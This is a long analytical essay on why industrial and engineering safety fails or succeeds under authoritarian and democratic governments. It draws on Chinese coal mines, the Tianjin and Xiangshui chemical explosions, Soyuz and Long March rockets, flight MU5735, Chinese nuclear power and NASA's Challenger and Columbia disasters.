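- Hu Haijun, head of the national mine safety agency's Shanxi bureau, named in AsiaOne's *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after deadly gas explosion*

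Shanxi's coal output was down on the previous year by 31.5 percent in June, 35.8 percent in July and 30.9 percent in August, a total loss of about 107 million tonnes. Other provinces replaced little of it, and by 11 September the price of a standard grade of coal had risen to 985 yuan a tonne, over 40 percent more than a year before, according to Yicai Global's *Coal Prices Shoot up Following Supply Drop* (2026).

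Officials began to turn back to production before the investigators had finished. On 25 July the governor, Lu Dongliang, told city mayors to help suspended mines pass inspection and restart. By late September winter was approaching, and power stations needed coal. On 26 September Lu called for "all-out" efforts to resume production and reverse the fall in output, while keeping to safety limits, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *山西煤矿爆炸后煤炭减产1亿吨 卢东亮表示将加速扭转下滑趋势*. The province would now track output daily and circulate the results weekly, Yicai reported.

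The campaign did change how some mines operate. An analyst told Yicai that mines were short of workers because they had removed subcontractors, and that they still had to pass a safety inspection before restarting. Subcontracted crews at Liushenyu had been paid by the tonne of coal or metre of tunnel, so removing such crews elsewhere could reduce the pressure to rush. It is unclear whether mines will keep them out once officials are tracking output every day.

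Officials also tighten control when they expect to be watched. In *The Impact of Political Cycle*, Nie, Jiang and Wang (2013) compared monthly coal accidents in China and found fewer accidents and deaths when provincial legislatures and advisory bodies held their annual meetings. Local governments often stop or slow mines at such times to avoid an embarrassing disaster. If that explains the result, mines did become safer, but only temporarily. However, officials also have the most reason to hide accidents during the meetings, so part of the drop may reflect changes in reporting.

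### Why recorded coal deaths fell

According to official figures, deaths in Chinese coal mines have fallen enormously since 2000. The table rounds the figures, and its counts for 2023 and 2024 are estimates from the official death rate and the tonnage of coal mined.

| Year | Recorded deaths | Deaths per million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 5,800 | 5.8 |
| 2002 | 7,000 | 4.9 |
| 2005 | 5,900 | 2.8 |
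| 2010 | 2,400 | 0.75 |
| 2015 | 600 | 0.16 |
| 2021 | 180 | 0.044 |
| 2022 | 245 | 0.054 |
| 2023 | 440 | 0.094 |
| 2024 | 280 | 0.059 |

In 2003 the rate was still 30 times that of South African mines, according to Dawn's *Chinese companies’ political connections can be lethal for employees* (2015). The rate for 2000 is probably too high, because statisticians later raised that year's output from about 1.0 to 1.4 billion tonnes, partly to include coal from illegal mines. The revised output gives a rate of about 4.2.

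Closing small mines was the most important early cause of the fall in the death rate. In 2005 township and village mines dug about 38 percent of China's coal, with about 5.5 deaths per million tonnes, compared with about 1.2 in larger mines. Weighted by output, these rates give the national rate of about 2.8. If the government had closed every small mine and the larger ones had replaced the coal at their usual death rate, the national rate would have fallen to 1.2. That would account for almost 60 percent of the drop between 2005 and 2024. But the actual rate in 2024 was about a twentieth of 1.2, so the larger mines must have become safer too.

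Mechanization explains part of this second decline. Coal-cutting machines let fewer miners produce more coal, so each tonne exposes fewer of them to gas and falling rock. Shanxi's roughly 800,000 mine workers produced 1.3 billion tonnes in 2025, or about 1,600 tonnes each. But the death rate per tonne can exaggerate how much safer each miner is. If output per worker doubles and each worker's risk stays the same, deaths per million tonnes fall by half.

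Enforcement is harder to separate from the other causes, because inspectors closed many of the small mines and ordered others to install gas drainage. McCarthy, Humayun and Gu (2026), in *China's worst coal mining blast in over a decade kills 90*, credit both consolidation and tighter regulation with the improvement since the early 2000s. The two studies of connections and local control suggest that the quality of enforcement matters, but neither shows how much of the national decline it caused.

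Mines could also be consolidated only on paper. Liushenyu was formed under Shanxi's 2009 program to merge small mines into larger ones, but iron mining in the same province provides a clearer example. China Daily's *Shanxi court sentences 41 people over fatal mine accidents* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a Shanxi court sentenced 41 people over 48 accidents that killed 54 people between 2006 and 2022. Two mine owners had merged their operations under a single licence in 2011 but kept running them separately. Members of their contracted teams failed to report some of the accidents, which delayed rescues, and the owners paid officials more than 11 million yuan in bribes.

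Under-reporting cannot explain most of the decline in coal deaths. If the true rate had stayed at its 2002 level, about 23,000 miners would have died in 2024, and companies would have had to hide almost 99 percent of the deaths. Even if they hid half, the true rate would have been about 0.12 deaths per million tonnes, roughly a fortieth of the 2002 rate. Concealment matters more for small changes from one year to the next. The rise in 2022 and 2023 may have come from more dangerous mining as the government pushed for extra coal after the 2021 power shortages, but better reporting could also have contributed.

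Major accidents have continued. In February 2023 the wall of an open-pit mine in Inner Mongolia collapsed and killed 53 people, and a fire at a mine in Guizhou killed 16 that September. The later accident at Liushenyu was the deadliest in Chinese mining since an explosion killed 108 people in Heilongjiang in 2009, according to KNBA's *Deadliest coal mine explosion in China in years* (2026). It killed more people in one evening than would die in Shanxi's coal mines in a whole year at the 2024 national death rate, which is about 77.

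In two smaller accidents in December 2025, managers still carried on after clear warning signs. At the Datonggou mine in Heilongjiang, water began to seep in, but crews kept digging until they broke into a flooded old working, and five people died. According to 孙 (2026), in *黑龙江鸡西大通沟煤矿“12·21”较大水害事故调查报告发布*, investigators recommended criminal charges against the mine's director and two engineers, and discipline for 27 other people. Three days later, coal and gas burst into a tunnel at the Daying mine in Yunnan and killed seven. Yicai's *云南镇雄大营煤矿“12·24”较大煤与瓦斯突出事故调查报告公布 40名责任人被追责问责* (2026) reports that the mine had already had an abnormal release of gas but did not treat the seam as prone to outbursts, and that investigators proposed action against 40 people.

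### The Tianjin explosions of 2015

Safety officials have given coal more attention than most other Chinese industries. At the port of Tianjin, near Beijing, regulators knew much less about what they were supervising. On the night of 12 August 2015, two explosions destroyed a hazardous-goods depot there and killed 165 people. Another eight were never found, and about 800 were injured.

Ruihai International Logistics had run the depot for less than three years. Its two main owners, the son of a former head of the port's police and a former executive at a state chemical company, held their shares in other people's names. After their arrest, they described using personal connections to win approvals, which is broadly consistent with the research on connected companies. Ruihai had a temporary permit for hazardous goods until October 2014, operated without one for about eight months, and received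 a full licence in June 2015, less than two months before the explosions.

Chinese rules required at least 1,000 metres between such a depot and homes or public buildings, but the nearest apartment blocks were only about 600 metres away. A private assessor had approved the site anyway. According to the State Council's investigators, the depot held more than 11,000 tonnes of hazardous goods that night. These included about 800 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, which Ruihai should not have been storing there, and 680 tonnes of sodium cyanide.

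They reconstructed the explosions as follows:

1. A container held nitrocellulose, a material used in lacquers that is safe only while damp. Its packaging had leaked, and the liquid that kept it damp evaporated in the summer heat.
2. The dry nitrocellulose began to decompose. It produced heat faster than the container could lose it, and caught fire at about 22:50.
3. The fire spread to neighbouring containers of other chemicals.
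4. At 23:34 the first explosion occurred. About 30 seconds later came a second, far larger one, mostly from ammonium nitrate. Together they had the force of roughly 450 tonnes of TNT.

The first firefighters arrived at about 22:56, some 38 minutes before the first explosion, but they had no reliable list of what was burning. The dead included 110 firefighters and police officers. Most of the firefighters who died belonged to a brigade run by the port company. That company also had a say in approving businesses on its land, so it combined commercial and regulatory roles, much as the Ministry of Railways had before the Wenzhou crash.

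Censors deleted posts about the disaster, and the national internet regulator punished 50 websites for spreading rumours. State television cut away from early press conferences when reporters began asking questions. Chinese journalists still investigated Ruihai's owners and its distance from the apartments. Public anger was too great for officials to ignore, and residents of the damaged buildings protested outside the press conferences.

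The official inquiry, published in February 2016, was fairly candid. The investigators explained the ignition in detail, listed the false documents and unlawful approvals, and blamed the city's transport, port, customs and safety officials. They proposed punishments for 123 people. By the end of that year, courts had convicted 49 people, including 25 officials. Within days of the explosions, the central government had also dismissed Yang Dongliang, the head of the national work safety agency and a deputy mayor of Tianjin until 2012, over alleged corruption. As at Wenzhou, the investigators exposed local failures but did not question the national leadership's priorities.

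### Whether the lessons reached Xiangshui

After the Tianjin explosions, the government ordered inspections of hazardous chemicals across China. Less than four years later, on 21 March 2019, waste at the Tianjiayi chemical plant in Xiangshui, Jiangsu province, caught fire and exploded, killing 78 people.

Tianjiayi made compounds by nitration, a process that also produces unstable waste, and had illegally stored some of this waste for more than seven years. The waste slowly heated up until it ignited, much as the nitrocellulose had at Tianjin. The general lesson of Tianjin was to look for any large store of material that can heat itself, but inspectors afterward concentrated on ports and warehouses. Local officials also regarded Tianjiayi's store as waste, which environmental rather than safety authorities supervised.

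In early 2018 national inspectors had listed 13 safety problems at the plant, and environmental officials had fined it several times. As at Tianjin, private consultants had supplied false assessments. Oversight failed because officials found faults and imposed fines but did not make sure that the company removed the danger.

Local authorities closed the whole industrial park. Jiangsu drafted a plan to cut its chemical companies from more than 5,000 to fewer than 1,000 by 2022, but later softened it. Closing plants reduced the danger to neighbours but did not address dishonesty among the remaining consultants.

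A fireworks explosion in Hunan in June 2025 suggests that false safety assessments were still a problem. An electric tricycle carrying explosive pellets overturned and blew up, killing nine people. Provincial investigators found that the company was rushing to meet a schedule, that a consultant had supplied a false safety assessment, and that local officials had put output and scale ahead of safety, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *湖南烟花爆炸事故调查报告出炉 32公职人员被追责问责*. This is a single case from an industry very different from ports, so it cannot show how common the problem is. But three official inquiries in ten years had now found the same type of false document.

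### For and against campaigns

The best argument for campaigns is that ordinary enforcement had failed at Liushenyu. A fine cost the owners less than they earned from hidden coal, and local officials gained from the mine's output. Only leaders above those officials had the authority to halt a third of the province's production and arrest the people who had protected the owners. In a democracy with independent courts, mining companies might have delayed closures on that scale for months. Campaigns also helped close thousands of small mines in the 2000s, which saved many lives even when officials treated the owners unfairly.

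However, stopping so many mines prevents few deaths for the amount of coal lost. At the national death rate of 2024, digging the 107 million tonnes that Shanxi lost in the summer of 2026 would have killed about six people, or about 63 if the suspended mines were ten times as dangerous as average. That coal was worth roughly 90 billion yuan at the average summer price in the port of Qinhuangdao. The campaign was therefore worth its cost mainly if it leads to repairs and deters owners from taking risks after the mines reopen. Semafor's *China coal mine explosion kills dozens* noted at the time that a crackdown threatened output during an international energy shock. This gave the government a strong reason to end the campaign early.

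Severe punishment also gives people more reason to hide deaths. Chinese rules place accidents in higher categories at 3, 10 and 30 deaths, and higher levels of government investigate the worse ones. A mine owner or county official who reports nine deaths instead of ten may avoid a provincial inquiry. Punishing officials for concealment as well as for deaths reduces this temptation only if someone is likely to find out.

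Survivors of the Liushenyu explosion told Chinese reporters that they had known about dangers in the mine, but miners had reasons not to tell inspectors about the fake doors and hidden tunnels. Many worked for subcontractors, who paid them by the tonne or the metre and could easily replace them. They had no independent union to protect them, because China allows no trade unions outside the official federation, which sent representatives to the State Council's investigation team after the explosion. If the accounts of advance warnings are correct, the miners also had good reason to distrust the inspectors.

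## How some authoritarian programs became reliable

China's airlines flew for more than eleven years without a fatal crash, under the same government whose inspectors missed hidden tunnels in Shanxi. Four cosmonauts had died aboard the Soviet Union's Soyuz spacecraft by 1971, but no one has died aboard one since. These records are the strongest evidence against the idea that authoritarian rule makes engineering unsafe in general.

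### Soyuz after 1971

Georgy Dobrovolsky, Vladislav Volkov and Viktor Patsayev spent 22 days aboard Salyut 1, the first space station, and left it in Soyuz 11 on 29 June 1971. A Soyuz has three modules, and only the middle one returns to Earth. Engineers had designed the explosive bolts between the modules to fire in sequence, but the bolts all fired at once. The shock opened an air valve in the cabin at an altitude of 168 kilometres. The crew had less than 20 seconds before they lost the ability to act. The valve was under their seats. The cosmonaut Alexei Leonov later tried closing one by hand and needed nearly a minute. The capsule landed automatically with all three men dead.

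The Soyuz 11 crew had no pressure suits because the cabin was too small for three men wearing them. Designers removed one seat and used the space for suits and life-support equipment. The new version flew without a crew in June 1972 and with two cosmonauts in September 1973, 27 months after the accident. A lighter design made room for three suited cosmonauts in 1980. Suits protect a crew against any loss of cabin air, not just one caused by a faulty valve.

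The Soviet Union did not publicly explain the deaths for almost two years. American planners were preparing the Skylab space station and could not rule out that long weightlessness had killed the crew. The secrecy did not prevent the redesign, because the engineers changing the spacecraft knew what had happened.

Soyuz rockets have since failed three times with a crew aboard:

- **April 1975.** Two rocket stages did not separate properly. The spacecraft broke away, and its two cosmonauts landed on a mountainside after a very violent descent.
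- **September 1983.** Fuel caught fire on the launch pad about 90 seconds before lift-off. The flames burned through the control cables, so controllers sent the abort command by radio. An escape rocket pulled the capsule clear seconds before the launcher exploded.
- **October 2018.** A booster struck the rocket's core about two minutes into the flight, and the Russian and American crew landed safely. Investigators found that workers had bent a sensor pin while attaching the booster. Russia announced this within three weeks and launched another crew on 3 December.

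So the rocket did have faults, but the crews survived because designers had given them a means of escape that did not depend on the part that failed. Crews died on two of the first ten crewed Soyuz flights, and none has died on the more than 130 since. That is too few flights to prove that Soyuz is safer than Western spacecraft, but the improvement is clear. It began under Brezhnev, long before censorship loosened, so political reform cannot explain it.

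### The crash of Intelsat 708

China's rockets had a poor reputation in the mid-1990s. Furniss reported for Flight International that debris from a Long March 2E that exploded in January 1995 killed six people and injured 23 near the Xichang launch centre in Sichuan. On 15 February 1996 the first Long March 3B took off from Xichang carrying Intelsat 708, an American-built communications satellite. The rocket tilted after two seconds, flew sideways and hit a hillside near the centre's main gate 22 seconds after lift-off.

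The number of deaths is still disputed. China Great Wall, the state company that sold the launch, first confirmed four dead and 52 injured, according to FlightGlobal. Xinhua raised the figures to six dead and 57 injured on 2 March. Israeli television then broadcast footage of flattened houses, and rumours put the toll as high as 500. A NASA safety briefing (2005) mentions personal accounts of more than 100 deaths.

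Chen, in *Mist around the CZ-3B disaster (part 2)*, considers hundreds of deaths very unlikely. Mayelin, the only large village near the crash site, probably had no more than 1,000 residents, and it kept growing afterwards. Villagers also recalled that evacuations before launches had begun in 1984. Chen adds that no evidence of mass deaths appeared on the Chinese internet in 17 years, but this is weaker support because censors can remove such evidence. He also could not prove the official count of six. Two of the dead were rocket engineers, whose names officials did not disclose until 2012.

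The crash was the third failure in 38 months involving a Long March rocket and an American-built satellite. On 27 February China Great Wall blamed a broken wire in the inner frame of the inertial measurement unit, the device that measures a rocket's orientation. Insurers refused to cover further launches without an independent review. The company then invited Wah Lim, an executive at Loral, which had built the satellite, to lead a committee of American, British and German experts.

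The Cox report, from a US congressional inquiry, gives the most detailed account of that review and is available from GovInfo. The reviewers objected that a broken wire in the inner frame did not explain all the flight data, and recommended testing two other possible faults as well. Chinese engineers later ruled out their first explanation and traced the failure to a different frame in the same unit. The US Defense Department concluded that the foreign reviewers had very likely led the engineers to this finding.

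The congressional inquiry was investigating an illegal transfer of technology, so its members had reason to emphasize how much the foreigners had helped. According to The Space Review's *Mist around the CZ-3B disaster (part 1)*, Chinese investigators had identified four possible failures by the end of March, before the committee first met. They might have found the right one anyway, but the insurers kept them from stopping at the first plausible answer. No Chinese body outside the space industry had comparable power over it.

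The US government halted the review in May 1996 and later shut Chinese rockets out of most of the commercial market. The rockets still improved: although another satellite reached the wrong orbit that August, the Long March family then went 15 years without a complete failure. About 97 percent of all Long March launches have succeeded.

### Closing a fault: the zeroing procedure

After the failures of the 1990s, China's main space contractor, the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), made a strict procedure for closing out faults compulsory. Engineers call it *guiling*, or "zeroing". Fan, Zhang and Xu (2025), who have long experience with tactical missiles, divide it into six steps:

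1. Locate the fault in a specific part.
2. Explain the physical mechanism that produced it.
3. Reproduce it in a test.
4. Correct it and verify that the correction works.
5. Check similar products for the same weakness.
6. Turn the lesson into a rule for future designs.

The Intelsat 708 investigation illustrates the early steps. By the end of February 1996, engineers had narrowed the fault to the inertial platform. They listed four ways it could have failed and eliminated three. In mid-May they ran a simulation with some real hardware, which pointed to the circuit that drives one of the platform's frames. Tests in June and July showed that a bad bond between gold and aluminium inside a power module had cut off the current.

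Reproducing a fault prevents engineers from settling on the most convenient explanation. An investigator can blame a careless worker or a broken wire with little evidence, but if that cause does not produce the recorded behaviour in a test, the investigation stays open.

CASC also requires managers to explain how the organization let the fault through. In this half of the procedure, they must reconstruct what happened, establish who was responsible, make corrections, deal seriously with culpable conduct and improve the rules. A profile of the method on a Shanghai district government's website calls the two halves "double zeroing" and traces the method to lessons CASC had collected since 1996. The armed forces had a similar standard for equipment by 1997 and replaced it in 2006 with GJB 5711-2006.

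None of these steps is unique to China. ISO's *Space systems — Closed loop problem solving management* (2015), a standard for much the same process, combines methods from major aerospace companies around the world. Chinese managers seem to have gained more from making the procedure compulsory than from inventing it. The 1984 warning about the RBMK's rods lapsed because the reactors could keep running without anyone having to show that a correction worked.

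The risk in the managerial half is that a search for culprits can make people hide faults. In July 2025 China's space agency announced lifelong accountability for the quality of commercial space projects, according to Taibo's *Implementation of Lifetime Accountability System for Quality Responsibility* (2025). This may make engineers more careful, but it also gives them a lifelong reason not to admit mistakes. The policy would conflict with James Reason's conditions for honest reporting.

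It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from zeroing. Chinese engineers gained experience with the same few rockets in those years, and they launched relatively rarely in the late 1990s. No published data separate the faults zeroing caught from those ordinary testing would have caught.

### Shenzhou-20 and the cracked window

In late 2025 Chinese managers had to decide whether to bring a crew home in a damaged spacecraft. Three astronauts on the Tiangong space station expected to return on 5 November in Shenzhou-20, the capsule that had brought them there. During final checks they noticed a small triangular mark at the edge of a window, according to SHINE's *How China responds to cracks in the window of Shenzhou-20*. They photographed it from inside, and a robotic arm took pictures from outside. Engineers on the ground concluded that the glass had cracked right through.

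Jia Shijin, the spacecraft's chief designer, said that a piece of debris no larger than a millimetre had probably hit the spacecraft (Beijing Review, 2025). Two research institutes ran wind-tunnel tests as an independent check. In the worst case Jia described (CGTN, 2025), the outer pane could come off during re-entry, the inner one could fail, and the cabin would lose its air, which is how the crew of Soyuz 11 died.

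Managers decided against using the capsule, so the crew came home on 14 November in Shenzhou-21, which had just delivered their replacements. DW reported that this left the new crew of three without a spacecraft fit to bring them home, until the program launched an empty Shenzhou-22 on 25 November, Beijing time. Managers had moved the risk to the new crew, who would have been in serious trouble if the station had caught fire during those 11 days. The gap was short because the program keeps a spare rocket and capsule ready, and Physics World reported that it could launch them within eight days. Russia had also sent an empty replacement to the International Space Station in 2023, after a Soyuz there lost its coolant.

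Astronauts fitted a repair device to the damaged capsule's window. The capsule then landed empty on 19 January 2026, after 270 days in orbit, according to David (2026) on Space.com.

The space agency did not at first disclose where the debris had hit or how bad the damage was. It announced the cracked window on 14 November, the day the crew landed. Almost all the details come from officials and state media, who had a success to publicize. Still, the main decisions were visible from outside, and they were the opposite of those made before Soyuz 1. Managers postponed a flight that the whole country was expecting, without requiring the doubters to prove that the window would break.

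### Airlines and flight MU5735

Chinese airlines had many fatal crashes in the 1990s. In November 1992 a Boeing 737 hit a mountain near Guilin and killed 141 people. In June 1994 a Soviet-built Tupolev carrying 160 people broke up near Xi'an because mechanics had swapped two connectors in its autopilot.

The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), the national regulator, ran the country's airlines itself until the 1980s. It later adopted rules that closely followed American ones. The FAA, Boeing and Airbus trained Chinese pilots, mechanics and inspectors, and the airlines replaced Soviet aircraft with Western ones. Auditors from the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, checked how well China supervised its carriers. Chinese airlines also wanted to fly abroad, and foreign governments could refuse new routes to airlines from countries with weak oversight.

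Chinese airlines flew more than 100 million hours between the Yichun crash, which killed 44 people in August 2010, and their next fatal accident, in March 2022. This record is more trustworthy than most Chinese accident statistics because the loss of an airliner is much harder to hide than deaths in a remote mine.

Chinese airlines have scanned flight recorders for unsafe flying since the late 1990s, but many penalized pilots for what the recordings showed. Their reliability does not come mainly from the protected reporting that Reason recommended. Automatic recording can make up for some of the reports that frightened people do not file, though it cannot detect a pilot's unspoken worries.

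On 21 March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737, flight MU5735, dived from cruising altitude into a hillside in Guangxi, killing all 132 people aboard. International rules call for a final report within a year if possible, and otherwise a statement on each anniversary. CAAC last published an update in March 2024, according to AsiaOne's *4 years after deadly China Eastern plane crash, investigators offer no answers* (2026). In its updates, CAAC reported finding no fault in the aircraft before take-off and no dangerous weather.

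American investigators, who had helped investigate the crash because Boeing built the aircraft, released some of their findings on 1 May 2026 in response to a public records request. The Straits Times' *Probe into fatal China Eastern plane crash* reports that the fuel switches for both engines moved to the cutoff position at 29,000 feet and the engines then slowed. Pilots normally cut off the fuel only after landing. The flight-data recorder lost power at about 26,000 feet, so it captured only the start of the dive.

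This looks like a deliberate act, but the data do not show who moved the switches. Sofokleous10's *Νέα δεδομένα για τη συντριβή Boeing 737 στην Κίνα* (2026) quotes an aviation specialist who said that the data could prove neither intent nor identity, though a double engine failure would hardly explain them. The cockpit recording might settle the question, but the Americans who recovered the audio gave it to China and kept no copy. According to View from the Wing's *Pilots Shut Off Both Engines Before China Eastern 737 Crash* (2026), Chinese authorities have refused requests for information because disclosure could endanger national security or social stability.

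If a pilot deliberately crashed MU5735, the accident is not evidence of poor maintenance or bad design. CAAC may also have quietly changed how Chinese airlines monitor their pilots' mental health. But airlines elsewhere have not seen the report, so they cannot learn from it. A full account of MU5735 could have helped investigators of a 2025 Air India crash, in which fuel switches also moved in flight.

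Accident reports also go unpublished outside authoritarian states. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, complained in March 2026 that many countries publish accident reports late, incompletely or not at all.

### Nuclear power and its outside reviewers

China has about 60 power reactors and, according to its regulator, has never had an event above level 1 on the seven-level international scale. The first large plant, at Daya Bay near Hong Kong, opened in 1994 with French reactors and operators who had trained in France. About a million people in Hong Kong had signed a petition against it after Chernobyl, so its managers knew that outsiders were watching. Within days of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the State Council suspended approvals for new plants and ordered inspections of all existing ones.

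Chinese plants also belong to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry founded after Chernobyl. Its teams of experienced operators visit a plant for several weeks, watch the staff at work and tell the managers what they are doing badly. The association keeps its reviews confidential, which makes managers more willing to show their weaknesses but prevents outsiders from checking how well Chinese plants perform or whether they act on the advice.

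China's nuclear safety record is weaker evidence than the airline record. Its reactors have run for fewer than 1,000 reactor-years, and serious accidents are too rare to expect one in that time. Officials also decide how to rate most small events.

An incident at the Taishan plant in 2021 shows both the value and the limits of foreign involvement. Fuel rods leaked radioactive gas into a reactor's cooling water. The French company Framatome, which had designed the reactor, asked the US government for permission to share technical information, and CNN reported the request in June. Chinese officials then acknowledged that about five of more than 60,000 fuel rods had probably been damaged, and said radiation outside the plant was normal. In July the French utility EDF, a part-owner, said it would have shut the reactor down if it had been in France. The Chinese operator shut it down a week later.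 The danger to the public was probably small, but without the foreign companies the public might not have heard about the leak.

### Testing the conditions of success

**Support from national leaders** brought these programs money, good staff and spare equipment. But Brezhnev and Ustinov also followed Soyuz 1 closely, and their interest contributed to Komarov's death. Leaders' attention makes an organization safer only if they care more about avoiding a disaster than about meeting a date. Shenzhou's managers could expect to be forgiven for a delay, while Mishin, who ran the Soyuz bureau in 1967, could not.

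**A stable design** lets engineers find faults one at a time. They have improved Soyuz in small steps for almost 60 years, whereas the N1 Moon rocket flew four times and its design never settled. But stability does not help if nobody acts on what operators learn, as when the Soviet Union kept the RBMK reactor's flawed control rods through more than a decade of warnings.

Reliable programs also got **fast feedback from visible failures**. A launch failure is hard to deny when the rocket hits a hillside on live television, and satellite customers can switch to another launch provider. China's high-speed railway improved after a crash that officials could not hide. A reactor or chemical store may have a dangerous fault for years without showing it, so someone needs to search for weaknesses before an accident. Fast, visible feedback is the hardest condition for a government to create by decree.

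Foreign standards did much to make Chinese aviation and nuclear power more reliable, because China bought designs whose makers had already learned from other countries' accidents. But Soviet engineers fixed Soyuz's flaws without foreign standards, and Chinese rocket engineers kept improving after the Americans left.

**Protection for specialists** mattered most when politics was violent. In June 1968, during the Cultural Revolution, a mob beat to death Yao Tongbin, a leading expert on rocket materials. Premier Zhou Enlai then ordered protection for a list of important scientists. Such protection lasted only as long as the patron held power. It also differed from protection from criticism, which had not helped the RBMK's designers.

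Historians and journalists notice these programs partly because they succeeded, and all of them had more money and prestige than a private coal mine. A ruler can give his personal attention and the best engineers to a few organizations, but not to every mine and warehouse. The programs' good records therefore show that authoritarian states can run some dangerous technology safely, but not that they can do so throughout their economies.

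A program can meet most of these conditions in secret. A government can fund it, keep its design stable and protect its engineers without telling the public anything. Even the zeroing procedure can work inside a closed missile factory, as long as the people who find a fault can tell everyone who builds or operates similar equipment. Soyuz met that requirement because one design bureau was responsible for the whole spacecraft, but the RBMK did not, because one ministry designed the reactor and another ran it.

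Foreign review needs more openness, but the reviewers can keep what they see confidential. Secrecy does the most harm when the people who need a lesson work for another organization or live in another country. For example, the withheld findings on MU5735 concern an aircraft type that airlines fly worldwide.

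## The same failures in democracies

Engineers in democracies with independent courts and a free press have launched a spacecraft with a known fault, left a nuclear plant exposed to a tsunami they had calculated in advance, and omitted a flight-control system from pilots' manuals. Hierarchy, deference, deadlines and secrecy can therefore defeat safety checks in democracies too.

### The evidence about Challenger's O-rings

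The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, assembled each booster from steel segments and sealed the joints with pairs of rubber O-rings. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring was supposed to hold.

NASA had chosen Thiokol in 1973 mainly because it was the cheapest of four bidders, although evaluators ranked it last for design and development. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the warnings that followed:

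- **1977.** Engineers filled a booster case with water under pressure. They expected the joint to close more tightly, but it opened by up to 1.3 millimetres. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which supervised the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable.
- **1978 and 1979.** Ray drafted two memos that his branch chief signed. The earlier one warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The commission found no reply to either.
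- **November 1981.** On the shuttle's second flight, gas burned 1.3 millimetres into a primary O-ring. Nobody reported this at the top-level review before the next flight.
- **December 1982.** Marshall accepted that the secondary ring was not a reliable backup and listed the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle.
- **January 1985.** After a launch with the O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest yet, engineers found jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that gas had passed the primary one.
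- **July 1985.** Gas had damaged a secondary ring in another joint, so Marshall imposed a formal restriction on launches. Lawrence Mulloy, its booster manager, then waived the restriction for six flights in a row.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January, forecasters predicted about 26°F (−3°C) for the launch the next morning. Thiokol's engineers in Utah were alarmed, and at 8:45 that evening they presented their case to NASA by telephone. Roger Boisjoly, their seal specialist, argued that cold rubber would take longer to fill the gap. NASA asked him to quantify the danger, but he could not, though he had been trying to get better data on the rubber since October. Someone pointed out that gas had leaked on a launch at 75°F.

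Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and said NASA might have to wait until April to launch.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. Then a senior vice president, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching. Lund testified that they had been looking for proof that the motor would fail, and that "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work".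 Soviet managers had put the same burden of proof on the doubters before Soyuz 1.

The officials in charge of the launch never heard about the argument. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to report it to them. Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard about Thiokol's concern at about 7 p.m., before the telephone conference, and learned at 5 a.m. the next day that Thiokol now recommended launching. He did not tell the launch officials either, and later testified that doing so was not in his reporting channel. The launch director testified that he would have stopped the countdown if he had known. Any official would have had good reason to say so afterwards, but the Rogers Commission also thought a launch would have been highly unlikely if the officials had known. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position "to accommodate a major customer".

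### Vaughan's explanation

Many social scientists first attributed the decision to launch Challenger to groupthink, according to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead, in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, that NASA and Thiokol had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Each time they found unexpected damage, they analysed it, concluded that the joint still had a safety margin, and approved the next flight. When that flight landed safely, the damage became part of what they considered normal, a process Vaughan named the normalization of deviance.

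Boisjoly's testimony supports her. He had accepted flying with eroded seals in normal weather, and objected only when the temperature fell outside their range of experience. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, stress that on this account a disaster can happen without villains, because competent people can sincerely believe a dangerous launch is safe.

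Vaughan also described "structural secrecy", in which division of labour and long reporting chains hide information without anyone ordering it. For example, Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, told the commission that Marshall had not classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the system that would have alerted him. He said Marshall had also arranged the money for new test joints directly with headquarters, and his office had not seen the request.

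A run of safe flights was poor evidence that the seals were sound. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft engineer, cites the estimates that the physicist Richard Feynman collected for the commission. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, NASA still had a 79 percent chance of completing 24 flights without a loss (0.99²⁴). If the managers were right, the chance was almost 100 percent, so 24 successes did little to show which group was right.

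Vaughan's theory explains the years of waivers better than it explains the response to the earliest warnings. Ray described the fault before the shuttle first flew, when there was no record of safe flights to reassure anyone. The cost of a redesign and Thiokol's wish to keep its customer are simpler explanations for that early response.

### What NASA had learned by 2003

Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing. Foam had fallen off on many earlier flights, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), managers postponed the deadline for a fix until after the next flight, and then until after Columbia's.

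NASA spent 32 months redesigning the booster joint after Challenger, and the new joint never failed. It also created a safety office at headquarters but did not give it the direct authority over safety staff that the Rogers Commission wanted. Over the following decade the shuttle program lost 40 percent of its purchasing power, and NASA cut safety staff to save money. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that one person held three safety positions. Employees were working evenings and weekends to meet a February 2004 launch date for part of the International Space Station.

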